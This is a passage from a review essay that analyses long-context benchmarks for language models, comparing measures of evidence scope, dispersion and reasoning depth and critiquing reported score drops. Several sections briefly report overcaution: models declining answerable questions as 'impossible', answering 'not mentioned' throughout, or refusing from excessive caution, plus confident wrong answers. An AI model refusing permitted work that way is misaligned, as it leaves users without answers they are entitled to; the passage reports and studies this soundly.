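The formula also changes the meaning of scope slightly, because Goldman and colleagues meant an absolute quantity of information and the formula gives a proportion. Adding 900,000 tokens of irrelevant text to the example above lowers scope from 0.6% to 0.06%, even though the reader still needs the same 600 tokens.

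Qin and colleagues add a third property, reasoning depth. They represent the reasoning from evidence to answer as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as looking up a fact or comparing two values, and an arrow joins each operation to any that uses its result. Depth is the number of nodes on the longest path. "Which film was released first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" has a depth of two, because the two release dates are separate lookups and the comparison depends on both. Finding the earliest of 50 films also has a depth of two, since the lookups don't depend on one another. Variable tracking has greater depth because each variable's value depends on the one before it.

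Depth is a poor measure of the amount of work. A count over any number of items is a single step under the rules for drawing the graphs, so tallying a list of 30,000 words can have the same depth as comparing two films.

### How much depends on marking the evidence

The formulas are exact, but someone has to decide which passages are evidence. When a benchmark supplied evidence, Qin and colleagues used it. Otherwise, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract every passage that might help with the question, and told it to include even sentences that were only "tangentially related". They then expanded each extract to its full paragraph or table. As a check, a second model had to answer the question correctly in all three attempts using only the marked text.

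That check shows that the marked text is enough, but some of it may be unnecessary, as Qin and colleagues point out. For scope, this error is probably tolerable. Marking a paragraph when one sentence would be enough might raise scope from 0.1% to 0.5%, but nearly all of the document would still be irrelevant.

Positional dispersion is more sensitive to marking mistakes. If the model marks the three passages clustered around token 50,000 and also a loosely related 200-token paragraph at token 5,000, positional dispersion rises from 0.002 to 0.45, although the question is no harder to answer. Mistakes like this would obscure any real relationship between positional dispersion and scores, so a weak relationship in such data could be an underestimate.

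Depth is uncertain for a different reason. Two models drew a graph for every question, and they agreed on the depth for 65.6% of questions. The rank correlation between their depths was 0.48. Two people then compared the graphs for 40 questions, and Qin and colleagues kept only the graphs by Gemini 3.7 Flash, which one of the two people often preferred. Depth is therefore a rough measure for a single question, though its average over thousands of questions may still be useful.

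### Cases where distance and difficulty differ

When a task is to retrieve two plain needles, one at the very start of a document and one at the very end, positional dispersion is 1.0, the maximum. But each needle is as easy to find as it would be alone, so the task shouldn't be at the top of the scale if "dispersed" is supposed to mean "hard to find".

The opposite happens when the evidence is a single, indirectly worded sentence. Suppose the question is which engineer in a long set of meeting notes has children, and the only clue is that Marta left early to collect the twins from nursery. Positional dispersion is 0 because there is only one passage, but the question shares no useful words with the clue, so the reader has to make an inference to recognise it. In the legal example, if paragraph 4(1) comes just before the passage that refers to it, positional dispersion is also close to 0,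 but the reader still has to combine the two.

Repeating a fact can raise positional dispersion when it should fall. If a document states a fact once, at token 50,000, positional dispersion is 0. If it also states the fact at tokens 10,000 and 90,000, the reader has three chances to find it, so the task is easier and dispersion is lower by the original definition. But if an annotator marks all three statements as evidence, positional dispersion rises to 0.80.

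Positional dispersion is undefined for counting syllables, because all of the text is evidence and the formula becomes 0/0. When nearly all of the text is evidence, the formula gives a meaningless value. For example, if everything in a 100,000-token document is evidence except a 100-token footnote, positional dispersion is 1.0 when the footnote is in the middle and 0 when it is at the very end. The measure only makes sense when most of the text is irrelevant. This is the case in LURCH, where the median scope is 0.66%, so we can't learn much from its results about tasks that use most of their input.

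The formula is still useful because anyone who has the marked evidence can compute positional dispersion and get the same number. Goldman and colleagues' definition covers more of what makes information hard to find, but two careful people can apply it to the same task and disagree. Positional dispersion leaves out obscurity and redundancy, and it captures only one aspect of sparsity, the amount of irrelevant text between the pieces of evidence.

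### Information coverage

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had already measured something like scope in *ETHIC*, a benchmark of tasks that use most of a long input. Their measure, information coverage, does not require marked evidence. They split the input into chunks with a maximum length of 512 (presumably tokens) and give GPT-4o each chunk separately with the question. GPT-4o labels whether the chunk "should be taken into account to answer the query". Coverage is the share of chunks labelled yes.

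ETHIC averages 91.0% by this measure, compared with 56.1% for ZeroSCROLLS, 16.5% for InfiniteBench and 9.6% for LooGLE, all earlier long-input benchmarks. Lee and colleagues give no figure for RULER or the plain needle test, because the proportion depends on the input length and number of needles the tester chooses.

The figures aren't comparable with scope as Qin and colleagues define it. A needle of about 15 tokens in a text of 32,000 tokens has a scope of about 0.05%. Coverage counts whole chunks, so the same needle, which falls in one of the text's 63 chunks, would have a coverage of 1.6%.

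A bigger difference is that coverage includes text the model has to check as well as text it has to use. One ETHIC task, listing every character name in a book, has 93.8% coverage. The books average about 77,000 tokens, so if a book has 80 names, 80 short phrases making up roughly 1% of the text would be enough to list them all. The task therefore has low scope under the original definition, which is the smallest amount of information needed to complete it.

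Coverage of 93.8% is still a fair description of the work, because any chunk of the book might contain a name to add to the list. A model searching for a needle may also have to go through the whole text, but it can stop once it finds the needle, so that search doesn't count as full coverage. High coverage therefore indicates that a model can't safely skip any of the text.

Judging each chunk alone also leads to errors, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. When the question is where a film's director was born, a judge who doesn't know who directed the film will see a chunk that gives only the birthplace as irrelevant. Coverage will therefore tend to be too low for questions that connect several facts. Scope in LURCH will tend to be too high, because its evidence includes whole paragraphs and loosely related passages. Some of the gap between ETHIC and benchmarks with many questions that connect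 several facts may come from the method of measurement.

Qin and colleagues considered two of ETHIC's tasks for LURCH but dropped both because only five questions remained after filtering and evidence annotation. The two measures have therefore mostly been used on different kinds of task.

### Which meaning each study uses

Qin and colleagues found that scores fall somewhat as dispersion rises, where dispersion means the distance between pieces of evidence. That result doesn't show that obscure wording hurts models, and experiments that reword a single needle don't test the effect of distance. Jalocha and Michelsen use the full definition, and their task qualifies mainly because its evidence is sparse and neither passage is enough without the other. The ETHIC results concern how much text a model has to take into account, which is closest to scope.

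In LongProc, Ye and colleagues use "dispersion" more loosely, for tasks in which a model has to gather many pieces of information from across the input. This usage combines distance with quantity, and sometimes with obscurity. When a model does badly on such a task, we can't tell from the label alone whether it failed to find the information, had too much of it to handle, or found everything but made mistakes in a long answer.

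## Short answers from hidden or scattered evidence

If dispersion makes long documents hard, it should lower scores even when the answer is a single name or number. Some researchers have tested this by making one piece of evidence hard to recognise, others by spreading several pieces across a document. Hard-to-recognise evidence has lowered scores by tens of points, although the largest measured drops are for older or smaller models. Spreading the evidence out seems to lower current models' scores by only a few points.

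### Needles that share no words with the question

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the word overlap between question and needle that makes an ordinary needle easy to find. In one item, the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and pick out the sentence without any matching word. The answer is still one name, and positional dispersion is still zero because there is only one piece of evidence.

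GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in texts of up to about 1,000 tokens, but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores at that length. GPT-4o's decline can't be due to ignorance of museums, because it answered nearly every question correctly in short texts. When Modarressi and colleagues used questions that repeat the needle's words, the models did far better in long texts, so the lack of shared words seems to cause the decline.

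*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which proposes a change to how models represent the position of words, reports scores for two small open-weight models on both RULER and NoLiMa. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4 to 77.0 on one of RULER's question-answering tasks and from 36.7 to 17.2 on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2 to 75.4 on the RULER task and from 30.6 to 4.0 on NoLiMa. A reader could not tell from the RULER scores alone that Qwen3-4B misses nearly every disguised needle at 32,000 tokens.

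Most of that gap has little to do with long inputs, though. Qwen2.5-7B was already 50 points worse on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, and the gap grew by only ten points by 32,000. Some of those 50 points may come from facts that a small model hasn't learned. But the proposed change, which uses the question to adjust the position information, raised the model's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 56.5. That suggests the model had learned the facts needed for many of the questions it missed, but failed to connect them with the right sentence.

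Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's items need outside knowledge, so the test measures that knowledge as well as the ability to recognize relevant text. Chroma tried to test recognition more directly by writing eight needles for each of two questions and varying how closely the needles resembled the question. It measured resemblance with embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the sentences have related meanings. The similarity scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.829, where 1 would mean the same direction.

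The experiment covered 18 models, eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. In short inputs, the better models found even the least similar needles. As the input grew, scores fell faster for the less similar needles. The needle's position made no notable difference. Only the amount of irrelevant text changed between lengths, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the decline. Chroma published these results mainly as charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Chroma has a commercial interest in such findings, but it released its code, and the direction agrees with NoLiMa's results.

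### Needles among similar text

Evidence can also be hard to find because other passages resemble it. One of Chroma's questions is about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The needle is the classmate's advice to write every week. The distractors include a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, and advice the narrator no longer believes. Several sentences therefore match a search for writing advice and college, so a model can't identify the needle by those topics alone.

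One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both are scored as failures, but they matter differently to someone relying on the output.

*UNREAL* (2026), which presents a single model for both searching and reading, reports a related result on NoLiMa. The model always received the passage with the answer, along with other passages. The other passages lowered the score more when a search had selected them as relevant than when they were random, and the gap widened as their number grew. Two inputs with the same length and evidence can therefore differ in difficulty because of the rest of the text.

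In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several similar requests, and it has to retrieve a particular one by number, such as the third request for a poem on the same subject. Since the requests share a topic, the model can identify the right one only by its place in the order. It has to find and count the earlier requests too, so a low MRCR score may reflect bad counting rather than a failure to find hidden evidence.

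It is also hard to guess what will make a needle difficult to find. All 18 models that Chroma tested did better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled, even though a stray sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Neither the informal definition of dispersion nor the formula for positional dispersion would have predicted this. In essays that discuss writing, needles about writing were harder to find than needles about search software, as expected, but in scientific papers the needle's topic made hardly any difference.

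### Chat histories with the irrelevant parts removed

Many practical questions need two or three facts from different places. LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, includes one about how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The answer is six, or seven if the last day counts. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did.

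Chroma gave models 306 of these questions in two versions. The full version had the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the focused version had only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the focused version. For models with a reasoning option, turning it on raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that a long history makes a simple calculation less reliable. We can learn little from it about dispersion in particular, because cutting 113,000 tokens to 300 removes the irrelevant text and the distractors and brings the two dates close together. A test that isolates the effect of distance would keep the length and the facts the same and change only where the facts are.

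### Moving ten facts around a novel

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested models on Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels of about two million tokens. They shortened the text to fill each model's context window and inserted ten invented facts about its characters. They placed the facts according to nine statistical distributions, some spreading them evenly and others concentrating them in the middle or at the two ends. Each model answered 30 questions in a single reply. Ten required a stated fact, ten required an inference from the facts, and ten tested whether the model would invent something the text didn't contain.

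In a separate experiment, the facts were all in one paragraph, which was placed at ten different depths. The table compares scores on the stated facts when every model's context window is full.

| Model and input length | One paragraph, average of ten depths | Spread evenly | Middle (normal) | Middle (Lorentzian) | Two ends (arcsine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1M tokens | 99 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
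| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272K | 89 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 175K | 68 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128K | 99 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

The abstract describes a "Distributional Collapse" in which performance drops significantly when evidence is dispersed. Claude 4.5 Haiku fits that description, since it found 68% of the facts when they were in a single paragraph and 30% when they were spread evenly. ChatGPT-5-mini's results don't match it. That model found all the facts when they were spread evenly or pushed to the two ends, but none when they clustered around the middle in the Lorentzian pattern, which is less dispersed by the formula for positional dispersion. The other two models did about equally well with most arrangements.

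The zero for ChatGPT-5-mini is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili compare it with the perfect score for facts at the two ends and report a probability of about one in 100,000 that chance would produce such a difference. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but all ten came from one reply. In that reply, the model also got every inference question wrong and every question about missing information right. Answering "not mentioned" to all 30 questions would produce exactly those scores, so a single refusal could explain the zero.

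The two middle patterns, normal and Lorentzian, are similar in shape, but both models scored very differently on them. ChatGPT-5-mini scored 60 on the normal pattern and 0 on the Lorentzian, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0 on the normal and 50 on the Lorentzian. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that one reply per pattern is too few to measure anything but a very large effect.

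An instruction not to make anything up had a more consistent effect on ChatGPT-5-mini. Its average score fell from 89% to 72% with the facts in one paragraph, and from 100% to 70% with the facts spread evenly. Kim and colleagues also saw scores fall when they allowed models to answer "none". In both cases, some apparent failures to find evidence are due to excessive caution about answering.

### Evidence that the author scattered

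Inserted facts may stand out from the surrounding text or sit in places where no author would put them. In *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using evidence already in the documents. They collected 214 technical incident reports and lesser-known works of English and Chinese fiction, looked for passages that together support a conclusion, and only then wrote questions. Of 3,506 candidates, 481 passed their checks.

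One item uses a work of fiction, about 950,000 tokens long, in which missing letters make two innocent people look guilty. Jack's aunt burned the letters that would have explained his departure, so he appears to have sailed against his family's wishes. Mamie returns with a child and has no proof of marriage until her husband comes back with the certificate. The model has to compare the two cases. The passages about Jack are about 9% of the way through the text, and those about Mamie are between 80% and 82%.

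Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.7% of the credit for this item. GPT-5.1 got 45.7% because it missed most of Mamie's story, and Qwen3.7-Plus got 36.7% because it merged the two cases into one general misunderstanding. MiniMax-M2.7 got zero because the text did not fit in its context window. Such zeros count towards a model's average, so the lowest overall scores partly reflect small context windows.

Across all 481 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 18 systems, at 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.0%. Three other models graded every answer against a list of required points, and their average agreed fairly well with two human experts on a sample of 60 answers. The answers are a little longer than a name or a number, but much shorter than the pages of output in LongProc.

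Scores generally fell with length, but not steadily. The six best systems averaged about 85% on documents of up to 128,000 tokens, 62% on those between 512,000 and 724,000, and 71% on those between 724,000 and a million. Each length range has its own documents and questions, which probably explains the final rise and may explain some of the earlier drop.

We can't tell how much of the missing 25 points is due to scattered evidence, because Chen and colleagues rejected candidates whose clues were close together, which left WildTrace with no localised questions for comparison. They did check that strong models could recover the core of each answer when given only the relevant passages, so the questions are answerable. But without the tested systems' full scores on those shorter inputs, we can't separate failures to find the passages from failures to reason about them.

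The differences between question types suggest that reasoning matters a good deal. Across the 18 systems, scores averaged 70% when several clues had to point to the same person or event, 61% for comparisons such as the one between Jack and Mamie, and 49% when the model had to work out what would have happened if something had gone differently. All of these questions have scattered clues, so scattering alone probably doesn't explain the 21-point difference.

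### Comparing questions with more and less scattered evidence

Unlike WildTrace, LURCH has a large number of questions whose evidence spans anywhere from a single block to the full length of the document. Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and kept 6,550 from 17 of them. The documents are real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. To exclude questions answerable from memory, they dropped those that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right without seeing the document. Three sources supply 71% of the remaining questions: DocFinQA (financial reports), HotpotQA (Wikipedia articles) and SciTrek (counting, sorting and comparing across scientific papers).

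Two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two open-weight ones, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, answered each question three times. They got most of the questions right, even though the evidence is usually under 1% of the document. Their overall average was about 85%, based on the scores that Qin and colleagues list for different groups of questions.

Scattered evidence may go along with other difficulties, so comparing raw averages would be misleading. Qin and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression:

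expected score = σ(*a*<sub>task</sub> + *a*<sub>model</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>)

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The two *a* terms account for differences in task difficulty and model ability. The four *x* values are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and reasoning depth, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. Each *b* measures how the score changes with one property while the other three, the task and the model stay the same. The coefficient for scope is −0.21, so a question with an expected score of 85% would drop to about 82% if its log scope were one standard deviation higher.

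The table shows the predicted change in score, in percentage points, when a property moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a task. Depth barely varies in eight of the 17 tasks, and those eight count as zero in depth's average. The last column therefore covers only the nine tasks where depth varies.

| Property | All 17 tasks | 95% confidence interval | Nine tasks with varying depth |
|---|---|---|---|
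| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 |

Dispersion has the smallest effect in both columns. The effect is probably real, since the interval excludes zero and the estimate is negative for all four models, though some individual models' intervals include zero. But a one-point difference is hard to notice in practice.

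Qin and colleagues also examined whether document length does more harm when evidence is scattered. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowers the predicted score by 1.13 points when dispersion is low and by 2.01 points when it is high. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, longer documents were associated with slightly higher scores when dispersion was low (up 0.64 points) and slightly lower scores when it was high (down 0.85 points).

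According to the abstract, performance "degrades sharply" when evidence is dispersed and stays relatively stable when it is localised. "Sharply" seems too strong for a drop of two points. That drop covers only the middle half of the lengths within one task, which is a fairly narrow range, and going from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens would presumably lower performance more. Still, the drop for dispersed evidence is only 0.88 points larger than the drop for localised evidence, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.45.

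Simple averages give somewhat larger differences. The next table divides the questions in each task into thirds by scope and by dispersion, and shows how far each group's score is above or below the average for that task and model.

| | Low dispersion | Middle dispersion | High dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scope | +3.6 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Middle scope | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| High scope | −2.0 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

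Questions that need little evidence and have low dispersion score 6.5 points higher than questions that need a lot of evidence and have high dispersion. Comparisons within each row give a better idea of what dispersion contributes. The gap between low and high dispersion is 3.8 points when the question needs little evidence, 2.1 points in the middle row and 0.9 points when it needs a lot. These figures don't adjust for length or reasoning depth, which may account for some of each gap.

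The lowest-scoring group combines high dispersion with deep reasoning, at 8.0 points below average, and SciTrek supplies 62% of its questions. At high dispersion, questions that need deep reasoning score 6.7 points lower than those that need little, but the difference falls to 0.8 points without SciTrek. The group's low score therefore may not show that scattered facts and long chains of reasoning make each other harder to handle. Qin and colleagues treat the combination as a subject for further study, which seems right.

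### How far to trust the one-point estimate

LURCH is observational and did not repeat any question with the evidence moved elsewhere in the document, so questions with scattered evidence may be harder for reasons that the regression leaves out. If so, the true effect of dispersion is even smaller than one point. Such associations can also be unstable. For example, higher scope goes with lower scores for three of the models but with scores 1.55 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the interval for that estimate excludes zero.

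Other problems could make the estimate too small. Mistakes in marking the evidence probably weaken its association with scores. The regression also compares questions only within the same task, so if SciTrek is harder than HotpotQA partly because its evidence is more scattered, the estimate leaves out that part of the effect.

Scope, dispersion and depth capture little of what makes some of these tasks much harder than others. Including the task in the regression reduces its prediction error by 4.5%, while including length, scope, dispersion and depth, but not the task, reduces it by only 0.7%. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a regression that already includes the task, the model and the length raises the reduction from 5.8% to 6.4%.

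Scattering the evidence for a short answer probably lowers current models' scores by one or two points over the range found in ordinary documents, and perhaps by four when the question needs very little evidence. GPT-4o lost 30 points on NoLiMa, where the evidence was not scattered at all. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because GPT-4o is from 2024 and the LURCH models are from 2026, and newer models may be much better at finding disguised clues. Even if the true effect of distance were three times the LURCH estimate, it would be too small to explain a drop of tens of points between a recall test and a harder task.

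## Short answers that depend on most of the input

A typical LURCH question needs less than 1% of its document, so a model can answer it by finding a few passages. Other questions have equally short answers that depend on nearly every line. In late 2025, several leading models scored below 50% on such questions with 128,000 tokens of input. Some of the same failures occur in texts of 200 tokens, and in other cases the model never gave an answer, so the low scores aren't clear evidence that models can't take in the whole of a long text.

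### A question that no passage answers

A file might contain 2,500 short reviews of phone apps, each with a date and a user number. One review reads "Great app! Works really well with Galaxy note 5", and another reads "Crash when set a demodulation! :(". The possible labels are "positive" and "negative", and the question is "In the above data, which of the labels is the most common?"

No review states the overall result, so the model can't find it by searching the file. It has to judge whether each review is positive, count the judgements, and go through the file without skipping or repeating a review. It can fail at any one of these while doing the other two well.

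Some questions of this kind need less of the file than they seem to. If 55% of the reviews are positive, a random sample of 300 would identify the more common label about 96% of the time. But an estimate of the exact number of positive reviews from the same sample would typically be off by more than 50. A model that skims can therefore do well at naming the more common label and very badly at counting the positive reviews.

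### Oolong

The reviews and the question come from *Oolong*, a benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025). Its synthetic half uses ten existing collections of short, labelled texts, such as news items and film reviews. Bertsch and colleagues removed entries that two weaker models both got wrong, at most 0.64% of any collection, so that single entries would be easy to judge. They then filled inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens with entries and wrote 400 test questions for each length. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500 app reviews or 330 film reviews.

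Some questions are about the labels in the whole file. Others add a condition, such as counting only the entries from certain users, or comparing how common a label was before and after a date. An answer that is a label, date or user must match exactly. A numerical answer scores 0.75<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is its distance from the correct number, so an answer that is off by one gets 75% of the credit, by five 24%, and by ten 6%. Guesses can also receive credit, since a random choice between two labels will often pick the more common one.

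The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have tallied every dice roll and spell by hand, and the questions ask for such totals. Rolls and spells are harder to separate than reviews because the players may discuss one roll for many lines, or take it back and roll again. Memory of the fans' statistics doesn't seem to help much. When Bertsch and colleagues withheld the transcripts and gave only the episode numbers, the best run got 6 of 100 questions right.

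| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

GPT-5 scored 39 points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000 on the same types of question, so the questions aren't too hard in themselves. But the longer file also has 16 times as many entries to judge and count, and the drop may come from that rather than from length itself.

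Newer models do better. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the synthetic questions at 128,000 tokens. The model scored 64% when it read the text directly, and 70% to 86% with software that let it search or split the text. With only 50 questions, the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it may be no better than Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the best current score could well be higher.

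### Questions that models left unanswered

Many of the lowest scores on Oolong are low because the model gave no answer. With 256,000-token inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit on 64% of the synthetic questions while still reasoning, and scored zero on each of them. Gemini 3 Pro reached the limit on 45% of questions at that length but only 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, where its score was slightly higher. Bertsch and colleagues couldn't explain the change.

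DeepSeek-R1's synthetic scores were between 12% and 14% at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is worse than guessing. The model tended to label the entries one by one until it ran out of tokens, and 56% of the responses Bertsch and colleagues sampled contained no answer. On the transcripts, it beat GPT-5-nano and scored 47.9% at 55,000 tokens. Its synthetic scores therefore reflect its approach to the task more than its ability to read a long text.

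GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, describing the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but those may have been easier.

### Failures in 200 tokens

Moon and Lim (2025), in *NeedleChain*, removed the irrelevant text, so the answer depends on every sentence. In one item, Cairo received $1,600 last week, Ramon earns twice as much as Cairo, Nala earns the same as Ramon, Kase the same as Nala, and Ryker twice as much as Kase. The question is how much Ryker got, and the answer is $6,400. Moon and Lim presented the sentences in this order, in reverse or shuffled, and varied their number from 5 to 200. For comparison, they also made lists that state each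 person's salary directly and asked for one of the salaries.

With 20 sentences, or about 200 tokens, GPT-4o always found a salary in the plain list. It solved 98% of the chains in forward order, 88.5% of the shuffled ones and 78.5% of the reversed ones. With 100 sentences, or about 1,000 tokens, it solved 36% of the forward chains and 26% of the shuffled ones. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 1.5% of reversed chains with 200 sentences but found 99.5% of the salaries in plain lists of the same size.

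These results show that a model can fail to combine information that would fit on half a page. They are weaker evidence about scope, because a longer chain also has more dependent steps, and greater reasoning depth lowers scores too. Reversing the sentences changes neither scope nor depth, but it lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 20 points at 20 sentences, so the order of the text matters a good deal even when the model needs all of it. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4o on chains this short.

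The scoring also makes results on the longer chains look worse. Moon and Lim count a response as wrong if its explanation leaves out any of the names, even when the final amount is right. But their prompt asks for "a brief explanation", which conflicts with naming 200 people. They report that omissions become a major source of error as the chains grow, especially in shuffled ones. In some of those cases, the model may have used a sentence without mentioning it in the explanation.

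### A few figures from every document

Company analysts compare figures across many reports, but they rarely need to classify 2,500 one-line reviews. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that compare figures in this way, covering financial reports, universities and property. One question is how many companies generated more net cash from financing than from operations.

To get reliable reference answers, Lu and colleagues first turned the documents into a table. For some of the collections, three language models extracted each figure several times, and only values with a clear majority went into the table. A database query then computed the correct answer. The model under test receives only the full documents and the question. Another model checks whether the tested model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, so a different way of writing a number doesn't count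 as a mistake.

In the shortest of CorpusQA's four settings, GPT-5 scored 82.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2%, both far above their Oolong scores at 128,000 tokens. This is probably because there is much less to count. Inputs in this setting average 92,500 tokens and every document has at least 10,240, so a typical input holds at most nine documents. The model needs a few figures from every document but not information from every page, so scope in the strict sense is also low.

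In the next setting, with inputs of about 905,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 50.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77.8% to 37.3%, and the open-weight MiniMax-M1 from 71.0% to 11.6%. Lu and colleagues treat this as evidence that models struggle as inputs get longer. But the longer inputs also contain about ten times as many documents, which gives the models more chances to make a mistake. If all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in the shorter setting came from misreading single documents, and any misreading spoiled the answer, the same error rate per document would predict a score of about 12% in the longer setting. Its actual score was four times that, presumably because many misreadings don't change the answer. The drop could therefore have happened even if the model read each document as well as it did in the shorter setting.

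Lu and colleagues also gave 12 questions at each length to a human expert, who got 75% right at the shortest length and 50% at the next. The expert ran out of time or gave up on a third of the longer ones. One person and 12 questions per length are too few to establish a human score, but the results suggest that the longer tasks are hard for people to do without a tool such as a spreadsheet.

In *MMReD*, Kurkin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2026) tested models on images as well as text and found more extreme failures on sequences of up to 128 observations. Their 24 tasks range from simple retrieval to ones that depend equally on every observation. At 128 observations, even leading reasoning models scored 0% on some tasks. The number of items again seems to matter, since 128 is few compared with the thousands of entries in Oolong.

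### How much of the failure is judging?

Bertsch and colleagues tested this by adding the correct label to every entry in the synthetic half of Oolong. The models then had to select and count the relevant entries, but not decide whether a review was positive. The four models tested gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points. If misjudged entries were accumulating, the gains should have grown with input length, but they did not do so consistently.

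The true contribution of judging is probably somewhat larger, because the labels can't help with the several question types that ask only which user or date appears most often. If those made up a third of the questions, an overall gain of 10.9 points would mean a gain of about 16 on the rest. The entries are also designed to be easy to judge. Sorting contract clauses by legal effect would presumably produce more mistakes than sorting app reviews.

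Even so, the gains are surprisingly small. Suppose a model judges 99% of 2,500 reviews correctly and counts perfectly. Its 25 mistakes would partly cancel out, leaving the total off by about four. Under Oolong's scoring rule, it would average only about 43% on questions that ask for a number, and perfect labels would raise that to 100%. Real models gained so little that their totals were probably far from exact for other reasons.

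On the transcripts, Bertsch and colleagues supplied background knowledge instead, such as a list of spell levels. GPT-5 gained 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6 on single episodes. This is a weaker test, because the model still had to work out from the conversation whether a roll had really happened.

### How much is counting?

Counting can fail in very short inputs. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), one open-weight model counted lists of 12 common words correctly 95% of the time, but lists of 13 only 5% of the time and lists of 15 never. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a similarly sudden failure in many models. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to some limit, then fell from above 80% to below 20% within a narrow range, typically a tenth of the limit. The limit varied about a hundredfold, depending on the model and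 how the items were written.

A model that can count 500 entries but not 1,000 would do well on a file of 400 reviews and badly on one of 2,500, however many tokens the files contained. Readers could easily mistake this sudden drop for a limit on context length.

Moon and Lim have the clearest evidence that arithmetic can cause most of the errors. They took the plain salary lists and asked for the total instead of one person's pay. GPT-4o got 96% right with five people, 27.5% with ten and 5% with 20. When it could use code, its score with 20 people rose to 73%. To write a correct program, it still had to copy all 20 salaries from the text, so in most cases it could read the list but couldn't add the salaries without code.

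Code didn't help in the same way with the chains. With code, GPT-4o's score fell from 76.5% to 74% on 50-sentence forward chains and rose from 36% to 42.5% on 100-sentence ones. Moon and Lim conclude that the models fail at integrating the text, not just at calculating. That seems right for GPT-4o. A program for a forward chain needs little more than one line for each sentence, in the same order, so the model must often have dropped or miscopied a sentence.

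### How much is covering the input?

The best way to test the effect of how much input a model has to check is to vary that amount while keeping the text and the answer the same. Jain and Velingker (2026) did this in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, using lists of random strings about 128,000 tokens long. They asked models to find five consecutive strings that met certain spelling conditions, and then to find every such sequence. Each list contained only one, so both questions had the same answer, but a model asked for every sequence has to check the whole list to be sure it has found them all.

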